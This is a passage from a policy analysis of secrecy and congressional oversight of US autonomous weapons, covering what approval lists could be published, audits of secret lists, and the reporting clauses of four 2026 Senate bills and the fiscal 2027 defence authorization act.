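Secrecy can also backfire on the officials who want it. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) quotes James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, on a surveillance programme that Edward Snowden had exposed. Clapper said the agencies would have avoided their problem if they had been open about the programme and the reasons for it from the start.

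Disclosure might also reassure other governments. Deeks told Lawfare that the United States' military allies need to understand its systems, and that their caution could make Washington more careful. Foreign buyers may prefer better-tested weapons. But the Pentagon can brief allies in private, so this is a stronger argument for telling them than for telling everyone. The effect on rivals is hard to predict, because a short list of approvals might calm a rival that had feared a large secret programme, while a long one might persuade it to speed up its own.

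### How each side could reply

Supporters of secrecy could accept that Congress needs more help and still oppose publishing anything. Deeks has proposed a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff. She has also suggested, and Patel supports, an independent expert board inside the executive branch with access to classified information. Either could give the defence committees better technical advice without informing an enemy.

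Officials might also make better decisions if they had to write down their reasons, even if no outsider read them. Deeks (2019) argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* that this improves national security decisions and imposes a modest but achievable check on them. Such a requirement would be a good safeguard against sloppy reviews, but it wouldn't help voters. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the decision but keep the full memo secret so that officials write frankly.

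Supporters of openness object that the mosaic argument has no obvious limit. Almost any fact could be useful to someone who already had the right related facts, and officials rarely know which facts an enemy has. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the theory as an uncontroversial description of the world but notes that it is usually used as an argument. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, went further, telling Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that the government can use it to justify withholding material it considers dangerous.

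A fairer test would require officials to tell at least the committees which public facts an enemy could combine with an entry, and what the enemy would learn from them. Officials could do this easily for the waiver, the batteries and the unit leaving for the Gulf, but would find it much harder for a statement that they approved four weapons last year.

Officials have changed their minds before about the danger of publishing totals, and may have overestimated it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NRO Declassifies Secret Spy Satellite History* (2011), the Director of Central Intelligence declared in 1998, under penalty of perjury, that disclosing the size of the intelligence budget request would damage national security. In February 2011, the Obama administration published the figure for the coming year. The change is a reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of harm,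 although the director may have been right in 1998, since circumstances had changed by 2011.

The companies' interests are a weak reason to withhold whole lists. A weapon's name and approval date reveal almost no technical data, and manufacturers often advertise their drones. If the lists are withheld, outsiders have few other ways to get the information, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors, according to the Miller Center excerpt.

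Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) also sets out Pozen's distinction between deep secrets, which outsiders do not even know they are missing, and shallow secrets, which they know something about. Pozen's remedy for deep secrets is general rather than specific disclosure. Section 1066 already provides some of this, because anyone who reads the law knows that the department should have four lists. A yearly statement that the Deputy Secretary had granted two waivers would go a little further. Reporters and voters would know to ask why, but an enemy would not know which weapons were involved.

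### Publishing after a delay

Michael Colaresi, a political scientist, defends a compromise in which governments can keep secrets at first but must reveal them later. The prospect of exposure should discourage officials from misusing secrecy, and the delay should protect current operations.

Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, tested whether this kind of oversight makes democracies weaker. The study used a new dataset on freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative oversight powers and press freedom. It analysed international disputes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each side's strength from the results of contests between pairs. In its basic form:

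Probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A country with a strength of 3 would therefore have a 60% chance of beating one with a strength of 2. Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win disputes and inflicted more casualties on their enemies than democracies without it.

This is useful evidence against the idea that oversight cripples a country's defence, but much weaker evidence for publishing a list of autonomous weapons. The study measured several institutions together, and countries that have them may be stronger for other reasons. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) also identified a gap in the theory, reporting that no known study had shown that democracies with more oversight after the fact can keep more secret in the meantime. Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee,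 added in a review of Colaresi's book that existing expert committees rarely look at foreign policy and mostly examine surveillance of a country's own citizens.

Tobias Gibson, a political scientist who wrote the Good Authority article, objected that Congress needs to examine executive actions when they happen, not afterwards. If investigators discover in 2033 that officials should have refused to approve a drone in 2028, they cannot undo five years of attacks. Delayed publication is compatible with prompt oversight, because the defence committees could see the lists immediately and the public could see them later.

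The length of the delay would determine who could use the information. A five-year delay is longer than a four-year presidential term, so voters could never use information about decisions from that term when the president ran for re-election. With a two-year delay, they would know before the election about decisions from roughly the first 21 months of the term.

Delaying publication works best for information that goes out of date, such as the reason for a waiver in a war that has ended. It works badly for technical weaknesses, because a flaw in a weapon that stays in service as long as the Phalanx gun could still be dangerous to reveal after 20 years. It would be better to publish such information after an event, such as a successful repair or the weapon's retirement, than after a fixed number of years.

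### What could be published, item by item

Patel doubts that existing models for notifying Congress would suit AI systems that run continuously, because those models are based on separate, identifiable actions. But each weapon approval is a separate decision that officials make on a particular date, so the department can decide item by item what to publish.

| Item | Value to the public | Plausible harm | Middle course |
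|---|---|---|---|
| Counts by status | Moderate: show whether officials use the process and how often they refuse | Very low | None needed |
| System names | High: let outsiders follow a weapon and ask about it | Low for public programmes, high for secret ones | A broad category, such as "uncrewed boat", for secret programmes |
| Approval dates | Moderate: help to show how quickly officials decide | Moderate: signal when a weapon is ready | The year now, the exact date later |
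| Existence of a waiver | High: shows that a weapon skipped review | Low to moderate: may hint at an operation | A yearly total |
| Waiver's rationale | High: helps readers judge whether the need was urgent | High: may reveal a shortage or a plan | A standard phrase now, a fuller summary after the waiver ends |
| Waiver's duration | Moderate: shows whether exceptions become permanent | Low to moderate: suggests how long a need will last | "Under a year" or "over a year" |
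| Reasons for refusal | High: show whether the review is strict | Moderate to high: may reveal a weakness or hurt a company | Totals by type, such as legal or testing problems |
| Conditions on approval | High: let outsiders ask whether troops kept to them | High: may show where a weapon works badly | A statement that conditions exist |
| Test results | Very high: the best evidence of how a weapon behaves | Very high: may show how to fool it | A short unclassified summary; faults after engineers fix them |
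| Places of use | High: help to link a weapon to civilian harm | High during operations | A region, or the exact place after the operation |

The items from the counts to the waiver durations are already in the section 1066 lists and waiver notifications, or are easy to work out from them, so publishing them would create little extra work. The department would have to add the other four items.

The case for publishing the counts is the strongest, even though outsiders would learn much less from them than from names. Knowing that three weapons were under review would be unlikely to help an enemy plan an attack or a countermeasure. A sudden jump in the count might suggest preparations for a war, but the Pentagon's public budget requests would probably do so earlier.

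Totals by reason for refusal need more care. If officials refused only one weapon in a year and the department gave the reason as "legal problems", anyone who knew which weapon had disappeared from a budget could link it to the refusal. The department could avoid this by combining several years and publishing the totals only once they covered, say, five refusals.

Congress already receives similar information about cyber weapons, which are usually at least as secret as drones. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, the Secretary of Defense must send the defence committees the aggregated results of legal reviews every quarter. This shows that summarising secret reviews is practical, but not that publishing the summaries is safe, because the law requires them to go only to the committees.

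For refusals and conditions, the department could also publish important interpretations of its rules without describing a weapon. Patel gives a precedent from surveillance, where Congress required officials to consider declassifying Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decisions that contain new or significant interpretations of the law. The public has learned how some programmes work from the released versions, even with parts blacked out. If the approvers decided that retraining a drone's software on a new kind of vehicle did not "substantially" change it, they could publish that rule without naming the drone. Outsiders would learn something about how strict the Directive is, and the rule would help other programme managers.

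Test results are the hardest item to publish safely. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants each AI system to have a standard model card, a short document covering its tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses, before the Pentagon awards a contract. The defence committees could read the full card, and the public could read a version that leaves out the details of known failures. The public version should at least disclose how many serious failures the testers found and how many remained, because omitting failures entirely would give too favourable a picture of the system.

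The case for publishing where a weapon was used is stronger after it kills civilians, because local people and the enemy already know about the attack. They may not know whether the weapon chose the target itself. The Pentagon's casualty report already gives the date and place of individual strikes, so it could add whether each one involved an autonomous weapon. This would reveal a little about how US forces fight, but it would also show investigators where to look for a faulty weapon or a bad approval.

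### Weapons that the government has already named

Publishing a weapon's name does less harm if the government has used that name in public for years. For example, the House committee's version of the fiscal 2025 defence authorization act includes a passage on the "development and fielding" of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to a summary by the Association of Old Crows (2024), a group for electronic warfare specialists. Any foreign intelligence service that reads congressional documents therefore already knows that the programme exists and that the Air Force intends to field the aircraft.

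Although the aircraft's name is public, listing it as a lethal autonomous weapon in a section 1066 report would imply that it can choose its own targets, which is not publicly known. A rival could then plan for an aircraft that keeps fighting after losing contact with its pilot. The harm seems fairly small, though not zero, because a cautious rival would probably plan for this anyway.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reports publicly each year on how weapons perform, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If the department has already published an account of a weapon's tests, it would be odd to treat the weapon's approval date as too dangerous to publish.

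This reasoning does not apply to weapons in secret programmes, where a weapon's name or even its type may be secret. For those, the public list could have an entry such as "one uncrewed aircraft, approved 2028". If even the type were too sensitive, the department could count the weapon only in the total.

### Could an auditor vouch for a secret list?

If the department kept the lists secret, independent auditors with security clearances could still compare them with the signed decisions and state publicly whether the lists were complete and whether every weapon that had left review had an explanation. The Government Accountability Office could do this for Congress, or the Pentagon's inspector general could do it from inside the department.

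The CIA's *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?*, a review of Lester's book on intelligence oversight, draws a similar distinction between accountability inside and outside the agencies. An inspector general is closer to the records but can be removed by the president. GAO is more independent of the Pentagon but may have more trouble getting the most secret files.

The auditor would have to start from the department's files, because starting from the lists would confirm that each entry had a decision behind it but would never uncover a decision the department had left out. A small sample could also miss omissions. If the department left five of 50 decisions off the lists and the auditor examined ten of the 50 at random, there would be about a 31% chance of missing all five. With so few decisions, the auditor could check every one.

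Finding weapons that a service had wrongly treated as exempt would require a broader search. A law published by GovInfo requires the Secretary to send Congress development and procurement schedules each year for weapons in the budget request. The auditor could start with those schedules, pick out the drones and missiles, ask for the written decision that each was exempt, and publish the number of decisions that were missing or looked wrong.

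GAO's October survey of ten military AI projects shows that an auditor can publish useful figures on a sensitive subject. The survey relied on officials' answers, while an audit of the lists would need documents. That audit would also have a firmer standard to apply, because the Directive sets out what approvers must verify before a weapon goes forward. By contrast, Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study, told KJZZ that the responsible-AI tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction.

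Even so, the auditor could confirm only that officials had followed the process. The Directive lets the approvers decide how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor could verify that they had judged a drone's error rate acceptable but not that they were right. Bad decisions would pass the audit as long as the list of them was complete and accurate. Voters would still not know which weapons the government had approved, outside engineers could not examine those weapons, and a rival state would have little reason to trust an American auditor.

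An audit could also make Congress less careful. Gibson warned that when more institutions share responsibility for oversight, each has more reason to leave the work to the others. Committee members with little time might read a favourable public statement from the auditor and skip the annex.

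## What would the bills of 2026 change?

Senators introduced several bills in 2026 that would give Congress more information about autonomous weapons than the section 1066 report does, mainly about accidents and weapons already in service. Four of them, all from Democrats, have reporting clauses, but none would make the Pentagon publish a list of weapons. By early December none had become law. Their best chance was through the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, which Congress was still negotiating.

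### Why so many bills appeared

The Pentagon was using models from Anthropic, an AI company that would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and in early 2026 it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Their contract dispute drew attention to how few of the limits on autonomous weapons are in law.

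Most of those limits are in the Directive, which the department can rewrite by itself, as Trump ordered it to do on 5 June. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between them.

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* three days before Trump's order. Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly wrote the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff of California wrote the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

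### What each bill would tell Congress

| | Coons–Reed | Kelly | Schiff | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | Yearly report until January 2037 | Report every six months, ending six years after enactment | Reports every six months, no end date | Yearly briefing, no end date |
| Recipients | Defence committees | Defence committees | Armed Services, Intelligence and Judiciary Committees | Armed Services Committees; all defence committees for certifications |
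| Weapons in service | Not specified | Summary of all autonomous weapons | One-off check of every AI-based weapon in use; regular list of those that break the rules | Notice before first deployment |
| Incidents | Not specified | Classified briefings on trends | Detailed account of critical incidents | Security breaches and worrying behaviour by AI models |
| Reasons for refusals | Not specified | No | No | No |
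| Must be public | Nothing | Testing standards | AI ethics principles and strategy | Nothing |

The summary in Kelly's bill would cover autonomous weapons "in development or fielded", so the committees would learn which weapons had reached the troops, which the section 1066 lists do not show. The summary would also include weapons that never need senior review, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, because the bill defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words as the Directive and has no exemptions from reporting. Semi-autonomous weapons would still be missing. But the bill requires only a "summary", not names, numbers or places, so the department could cover everything it has in a few paragraphs.

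Schiff's bill would produce the most complete list. Within about a year of enactment, the Secretary would have to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in use that relies on AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, and attest in writing whether each one complied. The committees could then see, for the first time, how the services had classified their weapons. The review would not cover older systems that do not use AI.

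A separate report every six months would list the fielded weapons that the department could not certify, the rule each one failed to meet, any justification for keeping it and a plan to fix or retire it. The bill is inconsistent about what happens to these weapons. After the one-off review, the Secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any that failed, but would also have to send a plan that includes any justification for "continued use". The Appropriations Committees are not among the recipients, which is odd for a bill that could take weapons out of service.

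Under Gillibrand's bill, the Secretary would notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before a deployment. The notice would describe the mission, the kind of target, the tests and the people accountable. In an emergency, the Secretary could send it up to 48 hours after the deployment. If it worked, this would be a big improvement on a list of approvals.

Gillibrand's bill might not require a notice for each autonomous weapon, because the notice is due before the first deployment of a "category" of AI application, and the bill treats all autonomous weapons as one category. An official could argue that a single notice covers all of them, or even that the Navy made the first deployment decades ago. The required contents of the notice suggest that Gillibrand wants one for each weapon, so a small change of wording would probably fix this.

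The same bill handles exempt weapons better. At least 30 days before fielding a semi-autonomous weapon, or one of the defensive weapons the bill allows, the Secretary would have to certify to the defence committees which exception applied and summarise the legal review and the tests. No current law requires the services to justify an exemption to Congress. But the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, so the certifications for a few novel drones could arrive among many for routine munitions.

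### Would Congress hear about accidents?

The section 1066 report leaves out incidents, but Kelly's bill would create a central repository for them, including near misses and cases in which a weapon picked the wrong target but did not fire. Near misses are likely to be much more common than disasters, so engineers can use them to find a pattern before anyone dies.

The committees would get a classified briefing at least twice a year on trends, systemic risks and corrective actions, but would not see the individual records. Like the briefings on changes to the Directive, these might leave them with little on paper. Schiff's bill would give them more by requiring written after-action reports with a "detailed accounting" of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. But the reports would cover only "significant operational use", which might exclude accidents in training.

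Kelly's repository would follow the example of aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. This is a sensible model because pilots are more willing to report their own mistakes when they trust the system not to punish them. NASA, which runs the main American system, also removes identifying details from the reports and puts them in a public database. Kelly's bill requires nothing similar. Many weapons incidents would be too sensitive to publish even without names, but a yearly count probably would not be.

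The House's version of the fiscal 2027 act includes a related programme that would track and fix problems with AI systems across the department, from development to operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would cover all military AI, so it is broader than Kelly's repository, but weapons might get less attention.

### Moving the review into law

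The Coons–Reed bill would change the review more than the reporting. It would write a review of autonomous weapons into title 10 of the U.S. Code and extend it to other military AI. The review would include many of the same checks as the Directive, and a future Secretary would need Congress's approval to weaken them.

Each clearance would last three years. If officials cleared the tank-hunting drone for fielding in November 2028, they would have to review it again by November 2031, even if nobody had changed it. An approval register would become much more useful because old approvals would expire. The bill would also apply to weapons that officials had approved or exempted under the Directive, unless one of the new exceptions covered them. To comply, the department would need to know which weapons it had exempted, and the committees could ask for that list.

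The annual report is disappointing by comparison, because the bill requires only that it cover "the administration of this section". The department could satisfy this with the four lists from section 1066, with reasons and incidents added, or with a page stating that reviews were continuing. The bill does not set a classification level. The report's main advantage is that it would run until January 2037, seven years after the section 1066 reports are due to end.

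The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), now includes much of this text and parts of Kelly's bill. One of those parts requires weapons to keep records of how they select targets, so that investigators can review an attack afterwards. The committee also softened some of the wording, changing Coons and Reed's "continuous and rigorous human oversight" to "appropriate human oversight".

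The number of people who must agree at each stage would also fall from three to one. Under the committee's version, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or anyone else the Secretary designated, would decide after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose approval would not be required. The change could also affect reporting, because the section 1066 list covers weapons that "senior defense officials" have approved. If the Secretary designated a fairly junior official, the department could argue that weapons that official approved did not belong on the list.

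The section 1066 lists also refer to approvals and waivers under the Directive or its successor. A clearance under the new law would be a statutory decision, so an official might claim that it fell under neither the Directive nor a successor. Congress could rule out that argument with one sentence, though it already seems weak, because Senate Bill 4784 calls the Directive's review a "predecessor" process, which implies that the new review is its successor.

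The original Coons–Reed bill has a similar problem with waivers. It would let the Under Secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review without telling Congress, either during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The waiver could last "for longer than one year", which looks like a drafting mistake for "no longer than". The committee improved on this by leaving the clause out of its list of review requirements.

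### Being told and being able to object

No existing reporting duty lets a committee stop a weapon, but two of the bills would make some weapons depend on what Congress does.

| Arrangement | When Congress hears | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver notification (current law) | Up to 30 days after the waiver | The waiver stands |
| Gillibrand's deployment notice | 15 days before the first deployment | The deployment goes ahead |
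| Coons–Reed exemption | At least 30 days before the exemption takes effect | The exemption takes effect |
| Gillibrand's joint resolution | Before fielding | The weapon stays banned |

The Coons–Reed bill would generally require people to monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons in use. A drone that flies beyond radio range could not meet that requirement, so the bill includes an exemption. For a weapon to qualify, the Secretary would have to complete the review, find the weapon safer and more reliable for the job than continuously supervised alternatives, and notify the four defence committees. The exemption would then apply unless one of them objected within 30 days.

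On paper this is a strong power, since a single committee could block a weapon that the other three wanted. The bill does not specify how a committee would object. If a letter from the chair were enough, one person could block the weapon.

The objection would probably be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a provision that let either chamber of Congress overrule the Attorney General's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties in this way only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A committee is only part of one chamber, so its veto is even harder to defend.

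In Chadha, the Court treated the House's vote as an exercise of legislative power even though Chadha was deportable by default. That weakens a reply supporters could make, that the committee's objection would not change anybody's rights because unmonitored weapons would be unlawful by default and the committee would only be declining to lift the ban.

If a court struck out the objection, the rest of the exemption might survive. In Chadha's case the Court removed the veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. The same approach here would leave a duty to notify the committees and then wait 30 days, which is much less open to constitutional challenge. Section 119 already requires a similar wait before a new special access programme begins.

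A case is unlikely to get that far, because few people could show that a committee's objection had harmed them. The more realistic danger is that the President would sign the act, declare the objection power invalid and treat an objection as advice. Even then, the Pentagon might hesitate to ignore a committee that controls its money or writes its laws.

The committee's version of the fiscal 2027 act may not include the objection power. Weapons that home in on a target an operator picked before or at launch now take its place in Senate Bill 4784's list of exceptions.

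Gillibrand's bill avoids the constitutional problem by requiring Congress to approve weapons through ordinary legislation. With a few exceptions, it would ban autonomous weapons until both chambers passed and the President signed a joint resolution approving a particular weapon or category. The exceptions are narrower than the Directive's and include no general exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. A supply robot with an autonomous cannon can currently skip senior review, but under the bill it would normally need an act of Congress.

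The resolution would leave committee automatically after 20 days, to stop the committee from blocking a request by not acting on it. Senators could debate the resolution for no more than ten hours. Approval would last three years. The Secretary's request would need a classified annex explaining why no semi-autonomous weapon could do the job, how the autonomous weapon would comply with the law of war, and what limits would apply.

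The bill requires a resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set", which could also be the only place where the public would learn a weapon's name. But the wording the bill prescribes for the fast-track resolution identifies the weapon only by the date of the Secretary's request, so Congress could vote in public on a weapon that most voters could not identify. A resolution that named the weapon would meet the naming requirement but might lose the fast track.

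### The case for and against the bills

Supporters want limits that the next Secretary cannot remove. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Senator Kelly wanted to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The overdue rewrite of the Directive strengthens the supporters' case, because Congress would not have to rely on a briefing to find out what the rules are if they were in a statute.

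The main argument against the bills is that a statute is much slower to amend than a directive. Emil Michael, one of the current approvers, expects the policy to change more often than in the past. If Congress wrote today's tests into law and engineers found better ones in 2028, the department might have to run both until the next defence authorization act.

This objection is reasonable for detailed rules on testing and design, but much weaker for reporting. A summary of fielded weapons or a count of incidents does not delay anything. The objection applies partly to the advance notices, because a 15-day wait would matter in a war, but the emergency exception would cover most such cases. The Coons–Reed exemption, however, has a 30-day wait with no emergency exception.

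Staffing may be a bigger problem. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon's operational test office to certify each unsupervised autonomous weapon before fielding and retest it after any significant software update. That office is already facing deep cuts. Unless Congress also paid for more testers, the office would have to delay weapons or certify them after only superficial testing.

People who want a ban could object that the Coons–Reed bill is too permissive. It would make it official policy to "maximize" uses of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, and would give unmonitored weapons a legal route into service. A supporter could fairly answer that the Directive already allows such weapons, with less notice to Congress. The strength of that answer depends on whether the alternative to the bill is a ban or the current rules. The current rules seem much more likely, since Republicans lead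 both Armed Services Committees.

### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own on 12 June by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A Republican-led committee was therefore willing to include a text that began with two Democrats. This is mildly encouraging for the text's supporters, although senators can vote for a bill with hundreds of sections without supporting every one.

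On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its bill, but the motion fell short of the 60 votes it needed because Democrats opposed it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July, largely along party lines, MeriTalk reported.

Negotiators were still working on the final version on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). A week later, there was no public sign of an agreed text. The deal on the fiscal 2025 act came in early December, so this one could come soon.

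The Pentagon hopes to win "acquisition and service-like authorities" for its new Autonomous Warfare Command, but this is also uncertain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the House committee's chair has doubts about the command. If the command did get these powers, Congress would need to make clear that the command had to submit its weapons for review, as the services do.

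The negotiators can drop a reporting clause without a separate vote or a public explanation, as may have happened to the deployment descriptions required by Jacobs's draft of section 1066. The new review could lose its annual report in the same way, or keep the report but with no required contents.

The final text could require publication. Senate Bill 4784 already requires the department to post on its website a releasable version of a yearly report on competition in the AI market. The same wording would work for autonomous weapons if Congress also specified what the public version had to contain.

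The effect on the existing duties is less clear. None of the section titles in Senate Bill 4784 refers to the section 1066 report or to 10 U.S.C. 130g, and the bill's own section 1066 is about protecting critical defence sites. But section 1073 is titled "Repeals of existing reporting requirements". Congress uses sections like this to end reports it no longer wants, and one line in the final version could end the reports on lethal autonomous weapons three years early.
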